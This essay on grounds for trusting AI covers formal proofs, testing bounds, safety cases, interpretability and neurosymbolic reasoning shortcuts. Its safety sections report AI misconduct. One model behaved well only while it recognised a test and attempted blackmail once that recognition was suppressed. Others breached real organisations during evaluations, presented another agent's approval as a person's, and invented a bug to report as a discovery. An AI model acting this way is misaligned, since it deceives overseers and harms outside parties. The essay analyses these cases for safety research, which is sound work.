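If someone tampers with the program in transit, the formula will usually change and the proof will no longer match it. If the proof still matches, the altered program is also safe. The recipient has to trust the policy, the software that computes the formula and the checker, but can ignore the supplier's reputation and methods.

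A neural network can be the untrusted author of the program. The check covers only what is in the policy, however, so a program that never writes outside its memory may still give wrong answers.

### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first well-known system to combine a powerful neural network with a checker in this way. It starts with a formal statement in Lean, such as "if m and n are even, then m + n is even". The network proposes a step, Lean carries it out, and Lean reports what remains to be proved:

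| Proposed step | What remains |
|---|---|
| Write m as a + a and n as b + b | Find a number c such that (a + a) + (b + b) = c + c |
| Choose c = a + b | (a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b) |
| Rearrange the sums | Nothing |

Lean returns an error if a step is malformed, but it accepts some steps that leave a goal that can't be proved. For example, choosing c = a would leave the equation (a + a) + (b + b) = a + a, which is false unless b is zero. AlphaProof therefore explores several branches, and its network estimates which are worth pursuing.

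Reinforcement learning improves the network's choice of proof steps. When the search finds a proof that Lean accepts, training makes the network more likely to propose the steps that led to it. Lean checks the proofs, so no person has to mark them, and the system can practise on every problem it has a formal statement for.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that very few problems existed in Lean, so DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million from ordinary language. The general training set contained 80 million formal problems. For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof also generates variants and trains on them before trying again. A wrongly translated problem can still have a valid proof, so the lectures' claim that Lean's verdicts completely eliminate hallucinations is true of the proofs but not of the translations.

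In 2024 AlphaProof and a second system, AlphaGeometry, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, which was enough for a silver medal. But people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

### Formal provers since 2024

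Later systems have done much better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) gives results for several of them, including some on the Putnam, a difficult competition for university students:

| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Olympiad 2025 | Gold-medal standard |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Putnam 2025 | 11 of 12 problems |
| AxiomProver | Putnam 2025 | 12 of 12 |
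| Numina-Lean-Agent | Putnam 2025 | 12 of 12 |

Competitions no longer separate the best provers well. Lean has a public leaderboard of harder problems, many of them research theorems that people have already proved in prose. AxiomProver leads it with 264 solved, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some projects still involve a lot of human help. In one, a mathematician guided the software for ten days to formalise a result in mathematical physics.

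Language models can also solve Olympiad problems to a high standard without a formal proof checker. In 2025 an OpenAI model solved five of the six Olympiad problems in ordinary prose, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Former medallists gave its proofs 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score.

Its advantage is clearer when nobody has an answer key. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a test of ten unpublished research problems. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' own trials, AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI at one point believed at least six of its own attempts were probably correct, but mathematicians then found possible gaps in at least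 one of them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish in such cases without expert review.

The strongest practical argument for checked outputs is that models can produce proofs much faster than experts can read them, and incorrect proofs look like correct ones. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues addressed this unreliability by having language models write their proofs in Lean, and tested the method on open problems on a large scale.

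### Writing a program with its proof

Researchers are also trying to get language models to write programs that come with proofs. Suppose an engineer at the chemical plant wants a function that limits pressure requests to 8 bar. The model has to produce three things:

- Specification: the result is at most 8, and if the request is at most 8, the result equals the request.
- Program: if the request is at most 8, return it; otherwise return 8.
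- Proof: if the request is at most 8, the result is the request, so both conditions hold. Otherwise the result is 8, so the first condition holds and the second doesn't apply.

Without its second condition, the specification would allow a function that always returns 0. Even the full specification allows the function to return 0 when the request is 9, which could be dangerous if the plant needs some pressure. Someone who understands the plant therefore has to read the specification, particularly if the model wrote it. Programs with loops are harder to verify because the proof also needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after each pass.

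How much of the proof the model must write depends on the language. In Dafny, and in Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust, an automatic solver fills in most of the details if the model supplies suitable hints. In Lean the model has to do more of the work itself. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for verified programs:

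| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The three collections contain different problems, so the languages account for only part of the gap. Dafny's rate is higher, but its users have to trust a large solver because no small checker verifies its output, whereas Lean's kernel checks each proof.

*VERINA* (2025), by Ye, Yan and colleagues, tested the three tasks separately on 189 problems in Lean. With one attempt per problem, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct programs for 61.4% of them, adequate specifications for 51.0% and successful proofs for only 3.6%. Proof was the bottleneck, but provers have improved so much since then that it is probably less of one now. Specifications may turn out to be harder, because a prover can retry until the kernel accepts its proof, but no kernel can check that a specification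 matches what the engineer wanted.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results by an internal model. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the document runs to 249 pages and every result has a formal proof that a machine can recheck. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the Lean proofs.

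A much larger release on 6 October was less thoroughly checked. After giving an internal model about 4,000 problems, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and admits that some of the unformalised results may be flawed.

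The first errors emerged within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct the statements of results. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

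If someone had faithfully translated the faulty argument into Lean, the kernel would have rejected it before the error could spread. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). This seems right, since outside mathematicians can confirm with almost no effort that the kernel accepts a proof, while an expert may need days to check each of the other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

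Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. Lean's kernel doesn't check relevance, since it accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is trivial or deep.

A formal check can't ensure that the prose is right either. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier-Stokes (which isn't one of the 722) doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who studied the paper because of its Lean certificate would have been reading an argument the kernel never checked.

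A Lean proof makes some of OpenAI's secrecy less important. The company didn't publish its prompts, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can replicate them. The missing information matters for judging what the model can do, but not whether a theorem is true, because Lean's kernel would give the same result if a team of mathematicians had secretly written the proof.

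OpenAI involved more outside experts for three further results, announced on 26 October. One is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that certain problems about satisfying logical formulas need exponential time in the worst case. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI published the proof with a Lean version, and that three complexity theorists will examine it, including two who helped to develop the hypothesis. The claimed algorithm counts the interpretations that make a formula true, so it could also be relevant to the counting problem that limits neurosymbolic systems, although an algorithm can take less than exponential time and still be too slow to use. OpenAI is withholding another proof, which is 1,147 pages long, while a committee of physicists decides whether it is correct.

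### The case against adding a checker afterwards

DARPA calls the tacked-on reasoning that CLARA is meant to replace "importantly limited". A natural reply is that a checked conclusion follows from its premises regardless of how the system found it. Building logic into the network might help it find more proofs, but can't make an accepted proof more valid.

The remaining problem is that the language model itself writes the premises. Proof-carrying code avoids this because the recipient sets the policy. In the same way, the chemical plant's engineers could write the pressure limits and the plant description themselves and let the network supply only the shutdown sequence and its proof.

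Explanation is harder to add afterwards. CLARA's definition of assurance requires it, and DARPA wants proofs built from vetted components, but a kernel will accept a proof that nobody understands. Infobae mentions a mathematician who couldn't follow OpenAI's manuscript on one of his favourite problems. This hardly matters if the only question is whether a theorem is true. But after an accident at the plant, investigators would want to know why the controller chose one shutdown sequence over another, and they couldn't learn that from a proof that the sequence stayed within the pressure limit. DARPA's objection is therefore persuasive if assurance includes explanation, and much less so if it only means that each output meets its specification.

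Reinforcement learning rewards a generator for any output the checker accepts, so training may push it towards outputs that exploit a bug in the kernel or a gap in the specification. A small kernel makes bugs less likely, but it does not fix a specification that allows the function to return 0 when somebody asks for 9 bar.

### Outputs without a certificate

This method suits mathematics unusually well because mathematicians can often state exactly what they want to prove. Most of what people ask AI systems for can't be stated so exactly. If a patient asks whether to have an operation, the best answer depends on uncertain evidence, the patient's circumstances and how much the patient minds each risk. A system could write all this down as premises and prove that the operation is the better choice, but any sensible doctor would then question the premises. Other tasks, such as writing a letter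 of condolence, involve even less that could be proved.

Some companies sell software that checks a chatbot's answers against a formal version of a policy, but the check depends on translating the answers correctly into formal terms. A proof about a physical action applies only to a description of the surroundings, which may be wrong.

An operator could reject any output without a certificate. That might work for the plant's shutdown sequences if engineers have prepared a simpler procedure for when the network can't find a proof in time. The same rule would block nearly everything a general assistant produces, so anyone who wants to rely on such an assistant needs other reasons to trust it.

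## The case for trusting AI without formal semantics

People often rely on medicines that nobody fully understands. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how they cause unconsciousness. Patients accept them because of clinical trials and a long record of successful operations. A hospital or a chemical plant might trust an AI system on similar grounds, even if nobody can state the rules it uses to reach its conclusions. This trust could extend to the many outputs, such as medical advice, that have no available proof.

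### Reliability as a reason to believe

Durán and Formanek (2018) developed a philosophical version of this idea for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. A simulation can involve far more steps than any person could check, and philosophers call such a process epistemically opaque. People could rarely be justified in believing a simulation's result if they had to check every step first.

Durán and Formanek reject this condition. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view, process reliabilism, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's analogy is an espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism, and add that scientists must have reasons to think the process is reliable. They describe four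 sources of such reasons, each of which is harder to apply to a neural network:

| Source | In a simulation | Difficulty with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | The program solves its equations correctly, and the results match measurements | There are usually no equations that define the right answer |
| Robustness | Differently built simulations agree | Networks trained on similar data may share mistakes |
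| History | Similar techniques have worked before | The record may belong to an earlier model |
| Expert knowledge | Experts chose the assumptions and know what results to expect | Nobody chose the rules that the network learned |

As an example of robustness, they cite two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy. The simulations agreed closely on when infections would peak, although one predicted that 5% to 10% more people would be infected. Their agreement is a good reason to trust the predicted timing, but not the exact number of cases.

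Durán and Formanek regard verification and validation as stronger evidence than expert opinion, which can be idiosyncratic. They also want scientists to justify the methods they use to establish reliability, but admit that they can't say where this chain of justification ends. Supporters of formal semantics have a similar problem, since anyone who relies on a proof checker also has to trust the computer that runs it.

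The lack of equations matters more. The people who write a simulation know what it is supposed to compute, even if they can't follow every step. Nobody has such a description of good medical advice, so most of the evidence about a network that gives medical advice has to come from tests and experience.

### What testing can establish

The plant's controller passed 3,000 tests without an error, which gave a bound of one in a thousand on its failure rate. The same calculation works for any large number of independent trials. A system that fails each trial with probability p passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. For large n, this is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. A bound of one in a million therefore requires about three million trials without a failure. If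 one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and a bound of one in a million then requires about 4.7 million trials.

NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software. Aircraft controls, for example, may be allowed no more than one failure in a billion hours. Three billion hours of testing would take one machine about 340,000 years, or a thousand machines about 340 years.

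Using two redundant programs shortens the testing only if engineers can assume that the programs fail independently. If each program fails in one hour out of 30,000, independent failures would coincide in about one hour out of 900 million, and testing each program for 90,000 hours would be enough to establish the individual rates. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that engineers can't simply assume independence, and different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Measuring how rarely the programs fail together requires the same impossibly long test.

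Many uses of AI don't need such low rates. Suppose a system at the chemical plant sorts 200 maintenance reports a day by urgency and has also passed 3,000 tests without a mistake. It then probably makes at most one mistake every five days. If a supervisor catches nine out of ten mistakes, at most about one gets through every 50 days. That is acceptable if the usual result is a late repair. Supporters of formal semantics can accept this, because their argument is about cases where mistakes have severe consequences.

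The bound no longer applies if a new supplier describes faults differently or a software update changes the system. The figures are also a poor guide to how the system will handle deliberate attacks. If the system fails on one message in a million, random tests will probably miss that message, but an attacker can search for it and send it every day.

### How developers argue that their models are safe

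*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Safety cases are one way to do this. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan trace them to older safety-critical industries and define a safety case as applying to a particular context, so a good average test score isn't enough.

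Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 shows how such arguments work in practice. Misalignment in the last row means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend:

| Question | Anthropic's conclusion | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have the capabilities that would help people create novel chemical or biological weapons? | No | It performs much like Claude Mythos 5.1 and shares several of the weaknesses that ruled this out for that model |
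| Can it replace Anthropic's researchers? | It is far from doing so | AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and outside tests are consistent with this |
| Could misalignment cause a catastrophe? | The risk is low | The argument in an earlier risk report |

The answer about weapons relies on an analogy with an earlier model, which is reasonable if the two models differ only modestly. The analogy could fail if Opus 5.5 has a new ability that the tests don't measure.

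The independent research organisation METR (2026) provided evidence about AI research. It had access to the model for ten business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR did not assess whether the model was aligned or verify that Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds, so its evaluation is useful evidence about one row of the table.

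Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the system card for the preceding model, complained that the autonomy tests were saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". A test is saturated when models score too well for it to measure their limits. The argument then depends more on the developer's judgement, and Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement a weak source of reliability on its own.

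Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which supports the conclusion about misalignment, is closer to a full safety case. Its central argument has eight claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and present in most situations. Anthropic gives four grounds for this:

- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experience with adversarially designed training makes it somewhat unlikely.
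- The training processes that Anthropic actually used are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- Anthropic's alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

No single ground is enough to support the conclusion, so the argument depends on how well the four combine. Suppose, for illustration, that each would miss a severely misaligned model one time in five. If the four were independent, they would all miss it only 0.2^4 = 0.16% of the time. If the same cause made them all fail, the figure could be as high as 20%. Butler and Finelli described the same problem with redundant programs, which may not fail independently.

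A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could be such a cause, and would affect both the alignment assessment and the apparent record of earlier models. The argument about training is less vulnerable because it doesn't depend only on the finished model's behaviour. Anthropic lists two possibilities as limitations of the report: that the model recognises tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

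The report also argues that Anthropic would probably catch or limit much of the harm from a misaligned model. Automated monitors examine the company's internal use of its models, while sandboxes (isolated computing environments), code reviews and classifiers can block some actions. Monitoring adds evidence from real use, where conditions may differ from those in tests. But it may detect a problem only after it has caused damage, so irreversible actions have to be stopped beforehand.

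A capable model can do harm through internal use, before any customer has access to it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models and, in some cases, internal deployment, where a model might get around the company's oversight.

A model can do well on one safety test and poorly on another. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores so far on an automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios. But according to the system card, when tested as an agent without the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in production, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. A company that runs the model without those safeguards can't rely on a safety case that includes them.

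### Interpretability as evidence

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. If researchers could read a model's unstated plans, they would depend less on its behaviour in tests. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents a method for doing part of this with Anthropic's Claude models.

Their Jacobian lens looks for internal states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. It works in three steps:

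1. For a given layer, calculate how a small change in its numbers h would affect the numbers in the last layer, h_final, at the same position or a later one.
2. Average these effects over 1,000 texts. The result is a table of numbers, J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.
3. Multiply the model's current state by J and apply its normal output step. This gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a score.

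The averaging separates the model's general disposition to produce a word from the effects of one text. A researcher can then read the highest-scoring words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", although that word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model used this representation. They replaced the "spider" component with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such replacements produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between a unit and a concept, because the researchers changed the representation and observed the predicted effect.

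Gurnee and colleagues also found that the lens misses some of the information a model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the representations that the lens reads changed the famous author it named from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model can evidently use information for routine tasks without going through these representations. They warn that a harmful habit might become similarly automatic, so they don't claim that monitoring these representations is sufficient.

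The lens also produces a list of words rather than sentences. "Valve", "pressure" and "closed" might mean that the valve is closed because the pressure is low, or that it must be closed before the pressure rises. The list has no truth conditions, so a proof checker couldn't use it, but an engineer could still use it to decide which cases to investigate.

In one such use, Gurnee and colleagues looked for words such as "fake" and "secretly" in a model that had learned during training to cheat on programming tasks. These words were prominent on 40 ordinary programming requests and almost absent in a version without that training. Forty requests are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even with no false alarms, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 7.5% on that rate. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would flag 10,000 of every million harmless conversations.

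### When a model recognises a test

The most worrying result comes from a test in which Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use as blackmail. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on its blackmail rate would be about 1.7%.

The lens, however, showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the emails. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed 28 words and fragments related to tests and fiction, and repeated the experiment:

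| | Normal model | Test-related words suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that called the situation a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

So the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, and more runs of the same kind would only have made the misleading bound look more precise. The new figure of 7% isn't a reliable estimate for real use either, because the runs came from only six prompts and suppressing so many concepts may have changed more than the model's recognition of the test. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons.

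This is a reason to combine behavioural evidence with interpretability rather than rely on behaviour alone. The lens revealed a problem that had not shown up in 180 successful runs, and developers can use the same method to repeat other safety tests.

### Would formal methods have prevented the failures?

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that in 2026 three of Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A malicious software package from one of them ran on 15 systems. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic later raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

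Formal methods could have helped if the specification had been right. Suppose a test's rules list the only computers a model may contact. Software can check the network settings against this list and block all other connections, without analyzing the model's reasoning. If a setting differs from the list, the check will find the error. But if someone has put a real company's computer on the list by mistake, the software can prove that the settings match the list and the attack will still go ahead.

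Gurnee and colleagues describe other failures from a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model got a second AI agent to approve an action, then presented this as a person's approval. In another, it failed to find a bug in some software, so it decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. Simple rules could cover much of this:

| Failure | Rule that software could enforce | What could still go wrong |
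|---|---|---|
| Attacking a real organisation | Contact only the listed computers | The list is wrong |
| Using another agent's approval | Act only with a signature from a person's private key | The person approves a harmful action |
| Inventing a bug | Accept only bugs that exist in the original code | The written report is misleading in other ways |

None of these rules requires the model's internal states to have truth conditions. The rules support using formal semantics for permissions and actions, but not the stronger claim that the whole system must reason in a formal language.

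All three are also easier to think of after the failure. Anthropic says it now tests models in scenarios based on real incidents, and that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than its recent models to exceed the limits it has been given. That is useful evidence about known problems. An operator can guard against unknown ones by forbidding every action that isn't explicitly allowed, but an agent restricted this way can't do much of the work people want from it.

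## Whether learned symbols mean what the logic assumes

Software can enforce a rule such as "contact only the listed computers" because a computer's address is already a symbol. Rules about pedestrians or closed valves are harder to enforce because camera images must first be turned into symbols. In a neurosymbolic system, a trained network does this. The logic guarantees that a car stops whenever the symbol "pedestrian" is true, but the network may fail to make the symbol true when a pedestrian is present.

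In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. He compared a purely symbolic system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more Chinese symbols and never to the things they stand for. Harnad suggested that neural networks could connect symbols to things by learning to recognise what the simplest symbols name.

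A proof checker can't detect that a learned symbol stands for the wrong thing. Sound inference rules are general because they preserve truth in every interpretation, including one in which "pedestrian" stands for red lights. The checker therefore accepts the same proofs whatever the symbols stand for.

### A car that swaps two concepts

Training usually rewards a network only for the right final answer, because labels for the intermediate concepts are expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), describes a failure that can result, called a reasoning shortcut, in which a system gives accurate answers that obey its rules but its concepts have the wrong meanings.

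Suppose a car learns from dashcam images labelled "stop" or "go", together with the rule that it must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The network could learn to report a red light when it sees a pedestrian, and a pedestrian when it sees a red light. Engineers then reuse it in an emergency vehicle that has to stop only for pedestrians:

| Scene | The network's report | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule |
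|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Goes, correctly | Goes, correctly |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stops, correctly | Stops for no reason |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stops, correctly | Drives at the pedestrian |
| Both | Both | Stops, correctly | Stops, correctly |

Every inference in the table is valid. No test of the ordinary rule can reveal the swap, because "or" treats its two parts alike. In the slightly different original example, from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023), the network reports pedestrians as red lights but still recognises red lights. An emergency vehicle that used this network wouldn't stop for pedestrians.

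The shortcut also undermines explanation and verification, two of the main reasons for using logic. If someone asks the car why it stopped for a pedestrian, it will report a red light that isn't there. If an engineer formally verifies that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, the proof will be correct, but it will show that the car stops for red lights, not for pedestrians.

### Counting the shortcuts

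Let g be the concepts that are really present in a scene, and let α(g) be the concepts that the network reports. The rules turn any set of concepts into an answer, which we can call β. The network gives the right answer for a scene when β(α(g)) = β(g). Marconato and colleagues prove that the number of maps α with a perfect training score is

N = Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data}

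where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. One of these maps is the intended one, α(g) = g, and the rest are shortcuts. The theorem assumes that the concepts determine the answer and that each image shows clearly which concepts are present, so blurry cameras play no part in it.

The driving example has four scenes and four reports, so there are 4^4 = 256 possible maps from scenes to reports. The network has to report "neither" when there is neither, since no other report lets the car go. For each of the other three scenes, any of three reports will stop the car. So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps get a perfect score, and 26 of them are shortcuts.

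More data often doesn't help. The count of 27 assumes that training covers every kind of scene. If no training image contains both a red light and a pedestrian, the network may report anything in that case, and the count rises to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. Some rules allow many more maps. If a system reads three on-off signals and learns only whether the number of "on" signals is odd, each answer is compatible with four of the eight combinations, so 4^8 = 65,536 maps score perfectly on complete data.

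*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. For instance, if the labels of two images must add up to 3, a network can swap 1 and 2 without breaking the constraint. Engineers can look for such symmetries in the rules before training the network.

### What the remedies remove

Marconato and colleagues' formula also shows what each remedy would do for the car:

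| What training uses | Maps with a perfect score |
|---|---|
| "Stop" and "go" labels for all four scenes | 27 |
| The same, with a penalty for giving different scenes the same report | 6 |
| The same labels, plus answers under the emergency rule | 4 |
| The same labels, plus labels for pedestrians | 4 |
| The same labels, plus labels for both concepts | 1 |
| The same labels, with detectors that each respond to only one concept | 1 |

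The swap gives every scene its own report, so it is one of the six maps that the penalty does not rule out. The emergency rule works better because its answers show whether there is a pedestrian, so they are as good as pedestrian labels. The three remaining shortcuts get only the red light wrong, and only when there is also a pedestrian, so the car behaves correctly under both rules, though a third rule could still expose the shortcuts.

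The last row is harder to achieve when both objects appear in the same image. If two handwritten digits come in separate images, engineers can run the same network on each image separately, so neither digit can affect the output for the other. But when a red light and a pedestrian appear in the same picture, a detector meant for one can learn to respond to the other.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the design of the system helps. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) encode rules and constraints in a single matrix. They conclude that how designers connect the logic to the network is critical to avoiding shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues argue in their overview that choosing another neurosymbolic architecture isn't enough. Both claims can be true, because a better connection may lead training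 towards the intended map more often even though the other 26 maps still have a perfect score.

### How often trained systems take them

The clearest measurements come from the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues on DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks. They trained each method on digit addition, with every pair of digits in the training data, until they had 30 networks that fitted the sums almost perfectly. When each image could influence how both digits were read, 96.7% of the networks trained with DeepProbLog learned a shortcut, as did 82.9% of those trained with semantic loss and 100% of those trained with Logic Tensor Networks. When the design kept the two digits separate, none did. This explains why DeepProbLog's digit reader did so well in its original tests, where the network read one image at a time.

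Keeping the digits separate wasn't enough when the training data had gaps. In one task, the networks were trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. In another, they were trained on only three pairs and had to output the sum, the product or both. The table gives the networks' F1 scores for recognising individual digits. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a network finds most examples of each digit and rarely reports a digit that isn't there.

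| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs, sums only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 16 pairs, with digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| 16 pairs, with digit labels and an entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| 3 pairs, sums only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 pairs, products only | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| 3 pairs, sums and products | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

The first row is alarming because the same networks scored between 85 and 99 on the sums while getting almost every digit wrong. The entropy penalty, which pushes a network to use all ten digits about equally often, worked well for two of the systems when combined with digit labels. By itself it did nothing for DeepProbLog. Labels by themselves also did little, which is consistent with the theorem, because it guarantees success only if the labels cover every concept in every kind of example.

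Learning two tasks at once worked best, which makes sense because the sum and product of two numbers determine the numbers, apart from their order. But this approach requires a second task that uses the same concepts, and many applications don't have an obvious one.

Results on real driving scenes were less encouraging. DeepProbLog had to choose among four actions, using 21 concepts such as "road clear" and rules that the output could never break:

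| Training | Score for actions | Score for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions and an entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

Concept labels greatly improved the learned concepts but made the actions slightly worse, so an engineer who chose a system by its driving score alone would pick one with poor concepts. Some of the labels were bad, particularly those needed for turning left. Today's better vision models would probably raise all these scores and could supply cheap concept labels. With those labels, the meaning of "pedestrian" would depend on how well the vision model recognises pedestrians.

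A system can also lose a meaning it has already learned. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) describes a DeepProbLog system that learned good concepts for one task and soon forgot them while training on a second, because a shortcut gave accurate answers on both. Engineers who update a system therefore need to retest its concepts, even if its answers are no worse.

### Networks that admit they can't tell

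Another approach is to make the network uncertain about concepts that its training doesn't settle. If the only information about an image is that the car had to stop, the network might reasonably predict either a red light or a pedestrian, with a probability of 0.5 each. Under the emergency rule, a car with this prediction could slow down or request help instead of driving on.

DeepProbLog can't represent that belief because it assumes the concepts are independent. This assumption pushes it towards certainty about at least one of them, as with the red and green lights that must not both be on. To get around this, Marconato and colleagues' overview describes combining several networks that have learned different shortcuts, or using diffusion models, which can represent beliefs in which concepts depend on each other.

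Several networks may all learn the same shortcut, which makes their agreement misleading. When they disagree, engineers can see which concepts to label first, which is useful when labels are expensive. Using this disagreement doesn't give the symbols the right meanings, but it makes the premises reflect the networks' uncertainty more accurately. For example, a system can't derive that the road is free of pedestrians from the premise "red light or pedestrian".

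### Testing whether a network implements an algorithm

Most networks already in use were trained without any logic, so they have no symbols with names like "pedestrian". Researchers can still ask whether a network works as if it were following a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction makes this question precise. Its central idea, according to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), is that the network and the algorithm have the same counterfactual behaviour. If someone changes a variable in the algorithm and makes the corresponding change inside the network, both should give the same new answer.

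Take the way children learn to add two-digit numbers. The algorithm adds the units, records whether there is a 1 to carry, and adds it to the tens. To test whether a language model has an internal state for the carry, a researcher would:

1. Give the model 27 + 64, which has a carry. The answer is 91.
2. Give it 18 + 11, which has no carry, and save the part of its internal state that supposedly represents the carry.
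3. Run 27 + 64 again, replacing that part of the state with the saved one.
4. Compare the new answer with the algorithm's. Without the carry, the algorithm gives 81.

The proportion of such replacements that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

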